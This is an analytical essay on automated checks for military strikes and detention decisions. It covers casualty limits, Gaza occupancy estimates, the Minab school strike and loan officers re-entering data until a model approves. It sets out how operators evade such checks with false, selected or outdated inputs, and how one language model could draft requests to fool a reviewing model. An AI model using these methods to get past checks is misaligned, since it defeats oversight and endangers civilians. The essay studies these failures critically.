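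Without a daily ceiling, a check would treat the hundredth strike of the day like the first. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". A check that tests strikes one at a time could have this effect even if it never made a mistake, because it would not add up the deaths across strikes.

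The army risked far more than 20 civilian lives to kill the most senior commanders. Four officers told the Times that generals or political leaders occasionally approved strikes that would endanger more than 100 civilians. One such strike, in late October, killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari and, by Airwars' estimate, at least 125 other people. A source told +972 Magazine that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill another commander, Ayman Nofal, whose location it knew only imprecisely. These approvals resemble overrides, since somebody senior had to accept a figure above the normal limit. The order of 7 October removed the need for such a decision when the forecast was 20 or lower.

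On 5 November 2023, the army began requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians. But mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered up to ten, which would have been unusual before the war.

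The evidence for these limits is better than the evidence about Lavender's thresholds. The Times reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew them. The army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed, but said that its methods were lawful and that the conflict had almost no parallel. This evidence does not settle whether its commanders were entitled to set such numbers.

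The effect of the higher limit is harder to isolate. Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere, but over the same weeks the army also dropped very large bombs, gave fewer warnings and often relied on a phone-based estimate of who was in a building. The army had bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander, in 2014, but it warned the neighbours three times and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing the house he was visiting. His brother said the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family.

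### American limits since 2001

The American casualty limit began as a way to get strikes approved. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001 an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, walking to his car with four other people. A lawyer at Central Command refused the strike on the grounds that the four were civilians. Gersten, who ran the drone operations cell, insisted they were bodyguards, but he could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

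Relabelling the four men would have solved the problem, but Central Command chose to set numerical limits instead. At a conference some months later, it worked out non-combatant casualty cut-off values (NCVs) in advance so that a commander could tell a lawyer, in Gersten's words, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." Gersten thinks such decisions belong to commanders, not lawyers, which may affect his account. His account still suggests that the limits' designers wanted them to permit strikes as well as prevent them.

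Immediately after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the threshold was 30, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, Marc Garlasco, then a Pentagon analyst, said that a strike on Saddam Hussein could kill up to 29 people without a problem, but that at 30 the planners had to ask the president or the defence secretary.

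Senior officials seem to have approved most requests. A book by Andrew Cockburn, cited by Business Insider, reports that they almost always did when the target was important enough. Gersten said that whenever he woke General Lloyd Austin to ask for a limit of 15 during the war against the Islamic State, Austin told him to do what he thought best. But requests that staff expected to fail may never have reached the top. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that many of the riskiest targets in Iraq were dropped or changed during planning. That left 24 to 28 targets that worried the planners, and American forces hit 20 of them.

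Human Rights Watch also describes strikes that combined a high casualty limit with weak evidence about the target. American aircraft made 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 and killed none of the leaders. The four strikes that the organisation investigated killed 42 civilians. Planners often relied on satellite-phone coordinates, which were accurate only to within 100 metres, so the target could be anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres.

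The number of civilian deaths to expect for each leader killed depends on the chance that a strike works. If a strike will kill 20 civilians and has an even chance of killing the leader, the force should expect 40 civilian deaths for each leader it kills. If the chance is one in ten, it should expect 200. A check that compared the 20 deaths per strike with a limit of 30 would approve both strikes.

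In the war against the Islamic State, American limits rose from a very low base. Six defence officials told Military Times (2016) that since late 2015 commanders had been able to accept up to ten civilian casualties in certain areas of Iraq and Syria. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last for a few hours. *New war rules emphasize need to avoid civilian casualties* (Baldor, December 2016) quotes a senior official who said that commanders had used the new authority only once in a year. A soldier in the special operations drone programme made it sound more routine. BuzzFeed News reports him saying, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot."

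*Civilian casualties are not inevitable*, a 2017 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, multiplied the limit of ten by the coalition's 4,589 air strikes in 2016 and calculated that American policy could have tolerated 45,890 civilian deaths. The article acknowledges that the real toll was much lower. Airwars counted at least 2,831 deaths, and the United States had confirmed 220. Airwars' count could be right even if commanders used the higher limit only once, because the limit applies only to forecast deaths. In March 2015, for example, when the limit was still zero, an American strike on a checkpoint at Hatra in Iraq probably killed four civilians.

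These are the main limits that officials and documents have disclosed:

| Place and period | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, surge from 2007 | As high as 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, surge of 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, during the surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, until late 2015 | 0 | Baldor |
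| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | Up to 10 | Military Times, Baldor |
| Afghanistan, early 2017 | 0 | Los Angeles Times |

The limits were normally secret, and the reports don't always agree. The two figures for the Afghan surge may describe different months or kinds of target. Defense Daily dates the end of the zero limit against the Islamic State to late 2016, a year later than the other reports.

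A comparison with Israel also has to account for the target's rank. Gersten said the American limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. The Israeli order allowed 20 for the most junior fighter. Comparing 20 with 30 therefore greatly understates the gap between the two armies for junior targets.

People who worked with the American limits disagree about whether they helped. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilian harm rises and falls with the limit commanders set. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero prolongs a war and gives a group like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco thought the limit served little purpose as long as the Pentagon never compared its forecasts with the actual deaths. All three could be right, since a low limit can make commanders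 more careful even if the forecast behind it is poor.

Garlasco said that when the Pentagon dropped the number in 2018, it was replaced by a broader practice of civilian harm mitigation, with more planning before strikes and more investigation afterwards. By 2025 about 200 people worked on it. Former staff told Allam that the Trump administration then cut roughly 90% of the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had polled top commanders before the cuts, and all of them wanted to keep the programme intact. In August 2026 the department was considering a partial restoration. In the meantime, American doctrine had no published casualty limit to loosen, and far fewer people had the job of questioning a forecast.

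### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

The clearest example of an institution editing its own software to remove a recommendation it didn't want comes from outside war. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people during their immigration cases. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the first study to publish the program's method, dates its use to 2012. Officers enter information about the person, and the program originally recommended either detention or release.

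In 2015 ICE removed the program's option of bond, which lets people leave detention if they pay a deposit, according to records that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained and The Intercept (2020) reported on. In mid-2017 ICE also removed the recommendation to release, according to ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, which left detention without bond as the only substantive recommendation the program could make. ICE also changed the scoring so that many people automatically received a high risk rating, however long they had lived in the country.

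An ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the option and added that staff could override the program, according to a journalist's records request reproduced in a letter from ICE (2018). But before the change, an officer had to disagree openly with the program to detain somebody against its recommendation, whereas afterwards, as NYCLU explains, the officer had to override it to release anybody.

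Evidence suggests that officers had started rejecting the program's advice in February 2017, some months before the edit. If so, their disagreement first appeared as overrides, which could be counted, and the agency then changed the program to match their decisions. An armed force whose commanders kept overriding a strike check would be tempted to do the same. It could treat the overrides as a sign that the threshold was too strict, loosen it, and then cite the drop in overrides as proof that the check was working well.

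From 2017, ICE's New York office almost stopped granting bond or release, according to data the civil liberties union obtained. The edit may not have caused the whole change, because officers had already begun to detain people against the program's advice. But it made detention the default and backed each detention with a formal risk assessment.

Detainees in New York sued ICE, and on 30 March 2020 a federal judge ordered the agency to decide their cases under policies no stricter than those it had used before June 2017. The judge could restore the earlier standard because the detainees' lawyers had found out roughly when the rules changed. In December NYCLU (2020) asked the court to enforce the order, arguing that ICE had still not complied after more than eight months.

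## Choosing what the check is told

ICE got the answers it wanted by changing its program. Operators can also get the answers they want by choosing what information they give a program, without changing its definitions or limits.

Suppose a cell wants to bomb a house at night, and the software will refuse if it expects more than five civilian deaths. Nine civilians sleep in the house. The cell could still enter the number three in any of these ways:

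- The number is false. A drone counted nine people, and the cell enters three.
- The number is selected. The drone saw nine people at dawn, three at noon and eight at dusk, and the cell submits only the noon video.
- The number is out of date. Three people lived there a month ago, when an analyst last looked, and a family of six has since moved in.
- The number is a cheap substitute for looking. Six people lived there before the war, half the district has left, and the cell enters three without sending a drone.

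Each time, the software compares three with five and approves the strike. It cannot tell these cases apart because it receives the number without any record of how the cell arrived at it. Extra fields for the figure's source and date would help honest users, but the cell would fill those in too and could falsify them.

An investigator has more evidence to work with. The drone's log contradicts a false entry, the unused videos may survive in an archive, and an old image usually carries a date. But if nobody looked, there is no picture to compare with the entry. To show that the force could have looked, the investigator would have to establish that a drone was free, the weather was clear and the target would have stayed long enough. The 1977 protocol requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify what they are attacking, so a dispute about not looking soon becomes one about what was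 feasible.

Not looking is also easy for the people involved. Nobody has to lie, and an officer who skips a drone pass may have a good reason, such as a more urgent job for the drone. Former personnel said that Talon Anvil turned its cameras away before impact, which would have left a similar gap in the record of what a strike did.

The closest thing to a working machine veto comes from a bank. The evidence from Gaza concerns a partly automated estimate, and the school strike in Minab went through human procedures with software in the background.

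### How the Israeli army estimated who was at home

Before bombing a building in Gaza, the Israeli army needed a figure for the civilians inside. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* sets out the method, which earlier press reports had described:

1. The army divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks.
2. An automatic system estimates how many phones are active in each sector from the signals that cell towers receive.
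3. The army compares phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the sector's residents are still there.
4. Intelligence officers assume that the residents of each building left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector.

The forecast for a building is therefore its pre-war population multiplied by the share of the sector's residents who remain. If half the residents have left the sector, a building that housed ten people counts as holding five. The army typically did not watch the building to see how many people were there.

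Human Rights Watch says the system was also used to monitor whether people had obeyed the order of 13 October 2023 to leave northern Gaza. Journalists who visited the army's southern headquarters saw a large map with each sector coloured by how far it had emptied. The system was tracking more than a million phones, roughly the number of active subscriptions in Gaza before the war. Officers said the map helped them decide what they could do in an area and which weapons to use. Such a map could help officers judge whether a district has mostly emptied, but assessing a strike on a house requires knowing who is inside it.

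Halving every forecast has the same effect as doubling the casualty limit. Under the army's limit of 20, a block with 40 pre-war residents would pass once the phone data suggested that half the sector's residents had left, and nobody would have to raise the limit to 40 or sign for the change.

### Where the estimate breaks

People in a war zone are spread unevenly. Imagine a sector with 100 houses and ten residents in each. Half of the 1,000 residents leave, and the other 500 crowd into the 25 houses that seem safest, 20 to a house. The model estimates five people in every house, so its total for the sector is right, but it is wrong about every house. With a limit of ten, the software would approve a strike on any of the crowded houses, and the strike would kill 20 people. Overestimating the number of people in the 75 empty houses does not make up for this, because it saves nobody.

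Families tend to leave or stay together, so even if nobody moves in with the neighbours, a ten-person house in a half-empty sector would usually hold ten people or none, rather than five. The army also chose many of these houses because it believed a particular man was at home, and his presence is some evidence that his family had stayed. Some fighters will have sent their families away and remained alone, but the houses the army bombed were probably still fuller than the average for their sectors, so the estimate would have been too low for them.

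Power cuts also lower the estimate. Israel cut its power lines to Gaza, and Gaza's only power station ran out of fuel and shut down. The model counts residents whose phones have lost power as having left. If nobody leaves a sector but half its phones go dead, the model halves the forecast for every house there. Human Rights Watch adds that cell towers locate a phone only approximately, and that damage to the network made the locations even less accurate.

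Children without phones are a subtler problem. The model compares current phone activity with earlier activity rather than counting each phone as one person, so when a whole family leaves, the loss of the parents' phone activity correctly reflects the children's departure too. The model fails when a family splits up. If a father takes the household's only phone south to look for shelter while a grandmother stays behind with three children, the phone data suggest that everyone has left. Just Security notes that it is unknown whether the army adjusted for young children, elderly people or people with disabilities.

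The starting population may also have been wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data for all 620 sectors in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, taken before more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the file, although it resembled the data in press accounts of the system. If the forecasts used the same figures, officers were multiplying an outdated population count by a rough estimate.

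### The warnings and the missing counts

According to media reports that Just Security cites, people inside the army and American military counterparts repeatedly warned senior Israeli officers that the method was inherently inaccurate. The obvious response was to compare some forecasts with the strikes' actual results. But the army reviewed few of its strikes and rarely tried to count the civilians killed in those it did review, so its officers could not tell how far off the model was.

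The American precedent is not much better, since the Pentagon also went years without systematically comparing its forecasts with actual deaths. The Israeli case differs in combining specific warnings with heavy use. An officer can plausibly treat a bad estimate as an honest approximation until someone warns about it. After that, it is harder to explain why nobody tested the estimate, especially because a review after the strike would not have delayed anything.

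The best defence of the method is that statistics can be more accurate than traditional intelligence. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of a few captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Spies had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed that the figure was 245. In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army might have had no time to gather anything better than phone data, and a rough estimate is better than none. Just Security expects the army to also cite Hamas's use of human shields, though the army has not explicitly addressed the legal questions about the method. American planners also use averages, estimating casualties from tables of how many people each type of building holds.

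But the mathematicians wanted a national total. Nobody could work out from Germany's output of 245 tanks a month how many were in a particular barn, which is the kind of number the Israeli army needed. An average can still be a reasonable starting point for that, provided somebody then checks it.

Just Security argues that the army could have checked visually. Gaza is about 25 miles long and at most 7.5 miles wide, drones cover it day and night, and the army can put a camera on any building within minutes or even seconds. A lack of time might excuse skipping visual confirmation in particular emergency strikes, but in Just Security's view it cannot justify skipping it routinely.

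This reply is mostly convincing, though it somewhat overstates what a quick look can do, because a drone cannot see through a roof and a frightened family may stay indoors all day. A camera would still catch some of the worst errors, for example by showing laundry and children in the yard of a house that the model had estimated to be almost empty. An Israeli government commission had already drawn this lesson from a 2002 air strike that killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 bystanders. It concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the army had put proper resources into examining the expected harm.

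### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156 dead, most of them children. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157, and Iranian state media reported 168.

The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to satellite images analysed by the Washington Post, a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and it had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that recent satellite imagery clearly shows a school, with painted walls and sports fields.

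The American target records were not updated when the building changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. But nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several times without updating its entry. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible and the targeting data outdated. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, attributes the error to old target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

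The Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, some three years after the school got its own entrances. If both dates are right, the picture's age cannot be the whole explanation, because even the old picture could have shown the wall. The building still had a label from before the wall went up, and the reviewers apparently did not compare the label with the picture.

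In Minab the facts changed while the input stayed the same, which is the reverse of what happens when an operator circumvents a check. A machine veto that relied on the database entry would have made the same error, because it would have treated the target as a naval building with few or no civilians in it. A rule that rejected old images might have helped, but only if the software used the date of the image. The date of the latest review would have made the file look current.

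There is no public evidence that anyone used the old data to get the strike approved, but the case may involve more than an oversight. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, someone with the authority to order another review chose not to, though that person may not have suspected that a school was on the list.

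### What the UN found, and what remains in dispute

The UN mission published its findings on 17 September 2026, after interviewing 73 people and examining satellite imagery, videos and munitions. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the report's finding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second upstairs, where children had gone.

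The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, one in Minab and one in the city of Lamerd. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the mission's report no credibility. The mission's report is not legally binding.

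Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, went further than the mission. In *School strike 'calculated' assault by US*, he argues that a country with such advanced and precise systems could only have hit the school on purpose. The mission's finding about the point of impact would fit either a deliberate strike or an unintentional database error, because a precise missile goes to the coordinates it is given, and here they belonged to a building that the database listed as military. The finding does rule out a stray missile or damage from a hit on the base next door.

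An honest error can still break the law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* reaches a similar conclusion from its own evidence that guided weapons struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. It is less clear whether this failure amounts to a war crime. Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. Lawyers were still examining the question in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) considered American accountability under the law of war in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

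The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its own investigation. It had not done so more than 120 days after the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), and still had not when the UN report came out. According to Airwars, by June the United States had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base.

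### Did Maven or a shortage of staff cause the error?

The Maven Smart System was certainly used in the wider campaign. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role. It says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in Minab.

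Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the United States had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would also have reviewed the targets in the last day or two before the strike. On this account, the mistake was in the records years before anyone connected a language model to Maven.

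Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI turned it into operations faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole. According to a White House count cited by the Arms Control Association, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

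That pace does not explain the failure to check this building. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a fixed target with a recent image. Checking 340 targets would take 170 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 21 people. The Pentagon could have found 21 people, and they could have started months before the war on targets that had been on a list for years. The speed of the campaign matters more for targets that Maven found during the fighting.

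Staffing may also have mattered because cuts to the Pentagon's civilian harm programme had removed people who might have pressed for newer images. It is hard to know whether they would have caught this error. Several reviewers had already seen the entry for the building, and another would have helped only by opening a recent picture or finding the note from 2019.

### What loan officers did with a rating model

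The clearest evidence of people adjusting inputs until software returns an approval comes from banking. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), studied about 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank. Loan officers entered facts about each customer into a rating model, and the bank refused the loan if the rating missed a cut-off. The officers had an incentive to lend more. They could not overrule the model, but they could change the entries and run it again.

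Officers made more attempts when the first rating was just below the cut-off than when it was just above. When the bank moved the cut-off, the extra attempts moved with it. Customers just above and just below a cut-off are much alike, so typing errors should be about equally common in both groups.

Part of this has an innocent explanation, since officers have good reason to look for a mistake when a customer has just been refused, but not when one has passed. But if the officers had only been fixing real mistakes, the new ratings should have been at least as reliable as anyone else's. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that loans with more attempts were more likely to default, even after accounting for the final rating. Some of the changes had evidently made customers look safer than they were.

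The bank's model was effectively a machine veto. It applied fixed rules to facts its users supplied, and it blocked the transaction. A strike check would put a targeting cell in much the same position as those users, especially if it identified the rule that blocked the strike, as Arkin's governor does. If the cell learned that its forecast was one death over the limit, it would know how much it had to lower the forecast to get the strike approved.

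Soldiers differ from loan officers in their motives and in what they risk. Members of a targeting cell earn no commission, but they may want a strike because they think the target will kill their friends, or because commanders measure success by counting dead militants. They may also care far more about a wrongly approved strike than a loan officer cares about a bad loan, and a false entry could lead to a court martial. Some of these differences would make soldiers more careful, so it would be a mistake to assume that they would manipulate inputs as often as the bank's loan officers did.

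Bad forecasts are harder for an army to detect than bad loans are for a bank. A bank finds out when the customer stops paying, but an army has to count the dead, which the Israeli army seldom did. The bank also recorded each attempt. Without those records, the researchers would have seen only many approved loans. If a strike check stored only the version that passed, the same habit could spread through a force without leaving a detectable pattern.

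### What a language model could check

A language model could read a whole strike request, including the parts that can't be expressed as numbers. Suppose the requesting unit writes, "Commander confirmed in residence. No civilians observed." The second sentence would be true if a drone had watched the house for six hours and seen nobody else, but also if nobody had watched the house at all. Even a model that applies the law correctly could approve the strike in both cases, because the description meets the legal test.

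A model's score on a test of targeting law is weak evidence of whether it would catch a misleading request, because such tests normally supply the facts and grade the reasoning. In a real review, the facts are in doubt, and the people who supplied them want the strike approved. A better test would give the model an honest and a doctored description of the same scene and check whether it asks for the evidence that would distinguish the two.

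A model given only the request could still catch some problems. It could detect that an image is older than the building work it is supposed to show, or that a house described as empty had visitors the previous evening. It could also compare a new request with an earlier one that the check refused, and prompt the unit to state what it had learned in between. In the invented case of the two men who unloaded a truck, the unit had learned nothing new.

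The most useful thing a model could add may be questions for the unit to answer, such as how long somebody watched the house and with which aircraft. If nobody watched, the unit would have to admit it or make something up. A made-up answer would leave a false statement that can be compared with a flight log, whereas an omission is very hard to prove.

The loan officers had to find a passing rating by trial and error, but a determined unit could have another language model draft a request that anticipated every question. The reviewing model would then receive complete, consistent and well-written descriptions of houses that nobody had looked at. Its approval might also make people less careful. Human Rights Watch points out that people sometimes keep relying on automated outputs even when other information contradicts them.

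Access to independent evidence would help an automated check more than legal skill would. The Air Force lawyers who reviewed Talon Anvil's strikes noticed questionable reports of gunmen by comparing the strike logs with drone footage. A model given only the logs would have had no reason to doubt that a man had a gun. In Minab, a model given only the target database would have found the site listed as a naval facility. With access to the separate intelligence tool, it might have found the analyst's 2019 note, and with a current satellite image it might have detected the play area.

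US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The protection this offers depends partly on whether the reviewing model uses different sources from the system that proposed the target. A model that picks out a building from an old record and later reviews the strike using that record is likely to repeat any mistake it made the first time.

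## When changing the rules is lawful command and when it is evasion

Some of the changes described so far came from people who had the authority to make them. General Townsend was entitled to let commanders on the scene approve strikes in Syria, and Central Command was entitled to set casualty limits in advance. If commanders may set the rules, it is not obvious why changing them would be wrong, even when the change allows a strike that the software would have blocked.

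Circumvention can be honest, as it may have been in the case of the two men who unloaded a truck. Evasion is the blameworthy kind, in which somebody changes an entry to get approval without caring whether the new entry is right.

### The case for the commander

A defender of command discretion would say that most of these changes are within a commander's authority. Commanders can relax or tighten their own rules of engagement as a war develops. The law gives no number of civilian deaths that counts as excessive, so raising the limit from five to ten does not move it away from a correct value. Software that applies the new limit is working as intended. If it kept applying the old one, its engineers or the previous commander would be deciding how to fight the war.

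Legal scholars support much of this. Wright reviewed commentaries, scholarship and court decisions and concluded that nobody can define "excessive" harm. Scholars don't even agree whether to judge a commander by what he actually thought or by what a reasonable commander would have thought. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, adds that reasonable commanders often weigh the same facts differently, and that the law is deliberately flexible instead of setting fixed lines.

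American policy now leans the same way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its behaviour to pursue the objectives they give it. It also orders the Department of War (the Pentagon) to ensure that no company can disable a system that American forces depend on. Five months earlier, the department had ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services (Department of War, 2026). Neither document stops the armed forces from building a machine veto for themselves, but a veto that commanders could not adjust would fit badly with both.

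Allam reports that critics of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme argue extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly.

The defender is right that a changed limit is not suspicious in itself, but the argument is much stronger for limits than for labels and data. A general who wants to bomb the house can order the force to accept more civilian deaths. Labelling the men who unloaded the truck as fighters is a factual claim, which can be false whoever enters it, and an order cannot make it true. Definitions fall somewhere in between. A force can write its own definition of a fighter, but whether it may attack the people who meet that definition depends on the law.

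### Does a check that the requester controls protect anyone?

The opposing argument says that a check is worthless once the people it is supposed to restrain can change its answer:

1. A check protects civilians only if its answer depends on facts that the requester does not control.
2. The requester controls the labels, the limits or the data.
3. So the check's approval adds no protection.

The first premise is too strong because it is true only of a targeting cell that wants the strike more than it wants the right answer. Pilots fill in every line of a pre-flight checklist, and the checklist still protects passengers because pilots want to land safely and sometimes forget things. A strike check could likewise remind a tired cell to look for a school.

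Professional duty also weakens the premise, since many officers would refuse to enter a false label even if nobody would find out. Some members of Talon Anvil refused to take part in strikes on people who did not seem to be fighting. A check may help people like them, because an analyst who would have gone along with a vague plan might balk at typing "fighter" next to a particular man's picture.

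But duty is least dependable when superiors want the strike. Talon Anvil's operators could ask for another analyst. According to Allam, Defense Secretary Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers a month after taking office and has described them as "roadblocks". *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) shows that senior officers can also do their duty and be overruled.

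The second premise depends on how much the requester controls. In the invented case of the commander's house, relabelling the six men as fighters cut the forecast to seven civilian deaths, so the strike passed a limit of ten. It would still have failed a limit of five, because nobody would have believed that the four women and three children were fighters too. A check can therefore still constrain a requester who has only partial control.

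It also matters who counts as the requester. Orenstein explains that for the strike on the school in Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the label and officers at Central Command used it to create the target coordinates. The label was wrong even though the officers did not control it. Preventing the people who want a strike from setting the labels protects against wishful entries but does not correct outdated ones.

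If the requester is a whole army, the second premise is nearly always true, because the army's headquarters sets the limits, decides who counts as a fighter and owns the drones. A check might restrain a sergeant, but only the law, the government or other outsiders could restrain the headquarters.

"No protection" is therefore an exaggeration, though an approval does become less informative. Suppose a check refuses 20 of 100 requests, and cells get 15 of the 20 through by changing an entry without new evidence. The check has still stopped five strikes, and may have discouraged others that nobody submitted. But an inspector now has 95 approvals that look the same, and 15 of them are worthless. Those 15 could do harm if they make a commander more confident. Orenstein worries that software may have given the old label in Minab "a false aura of analytical confidence".

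### Five tests for evasion

An investigator who finds a changed entry could ask:

- Did somebody make the change before or after a refusal? A change that follows an hour after a refusal looks like a response to it.
- Who made it? A person who is not asking for the strike has less reason to bend the rules.
- Does it apply to one strike or to all of them? It is harder to tailor a general rule to a single house.
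- Did it rest on new evidence?
- Do the strikes it permits still meet the legal minimum? They must be aimed at lawful targets, cause no excessive civilian harm and follow feasible efforts to verify the target.

A change that fails the last test is unlawful whatever the motive. The other four tests provide clues about motive, and those clues can conflict.

Suppose rebels start firing rockets at a city from crowded districts. The commander of the campaign raises the limit for strikes on rocket launchers from five civilian deaths to ten. The order covers every unit, and nobody has yet asked to hit a particular launcher. This is lawful command, not circumvention, because the rocket fire has increased the military value of destroying a launcher. The order would be harder to defend if it also raised the limit for strikes on money changers, or if it stayed in force after the rockets stopped. Officers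 would still have to judge each strike, since one that kills nine civilians to destroy a broken launcher is within the limit but could still be disproportionate.

Suppose a headquarters wants 50 targets a day but its analysts can find only 30, so it orders them to count anyone who delivers food to fighters as a fighter. The order comes from a senior officer, applies to every strike and does not follow a refusal, so it passes the first three tests as easily as the rocket order did. But the headquarters widened the definition because it was short of targets, not because anyone had learned something new about the people delivering the food. The order probably also fails the legal test, since even the Pentagon has said that it would count people who merely sold food to fighters as civilians. If the officer B. was right that his unit lowered Lavender's threshold on days with too few targets, that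 change had the same fault.

A correction can do badly on the first three tests and still be right. Say the software refuses a strike because its list shows the target building as a clinic. A junior analyst in the cell calls the aid group that ran the clinic and learns that it moved out in spring. Recent drone video shows men assembling rockets in the yard. The analyst removes the building from the list, for this one strike and after a refusal. A ban on changes after a refusal would stop the cell from using this information.

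A refusal can also be a good reason to reconsider a rule. Central Command worked out its casualty limits some months after one of its lawyers refused the strike on Mullah Omar. It had learned nothing new about the four people with him, but this was a policy decision because the limits came too late to permit that strike and applied to later ones. If a general had instead raised a limit from zero to four for ten minutes while Omar walked to his car, he would have been overriding the refusal without signing for it. He might have been entitled to accept four deaths, but he should have stated openly that he was doing so.

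The American boat strikes are harder to judge because the change came from the top. Hegseth's order preceded the first strike and covered the whole campaign, and few people in the government had more authority to give it. But his authority is not evidence about who was on the boats, and the order did not require the military to identify anyone on board. On the public evidence, the strikes probably fail the legal test. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's count for 2025 left out everyone killed on the boats, as one would expect if the Pentagon does not regard the crews as civilians.

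The first three tests would be easy to automate, since a log could record who made each change, when, and for which strikes. But they produced the wrong result for the clinic and could not distinguish the rocket order from the quota. The two tests that could distinguish them require someone to examine the evidence and apply the law.

### Who answers for the strike

Ronald Arkin's team designed a component of their armed robot's software, called the responsibility advisor, to record who is responsible. The operator interacts with it before a mission and whenever somebody wants to override the ethical governor.

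In the system Arkin and colleagues describe, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training before a mission, and a server checks them. The operator picks a mission that a superior has already authorised. The advisor then shows the obligations to use force one at a time, followed by news stories about similar cases. It also shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator was trained. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

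Before an operator can override a refusal to fire, the advisor lists every prohibition the shot would violate and explains why, and the operator must check off each one. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also authorise the override. The system logs the event and notifies lawyers in the US military and "International Authorities". Stopping a shot takes only one person and no explanation. This is sensible because a mistaken refusal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken killing.

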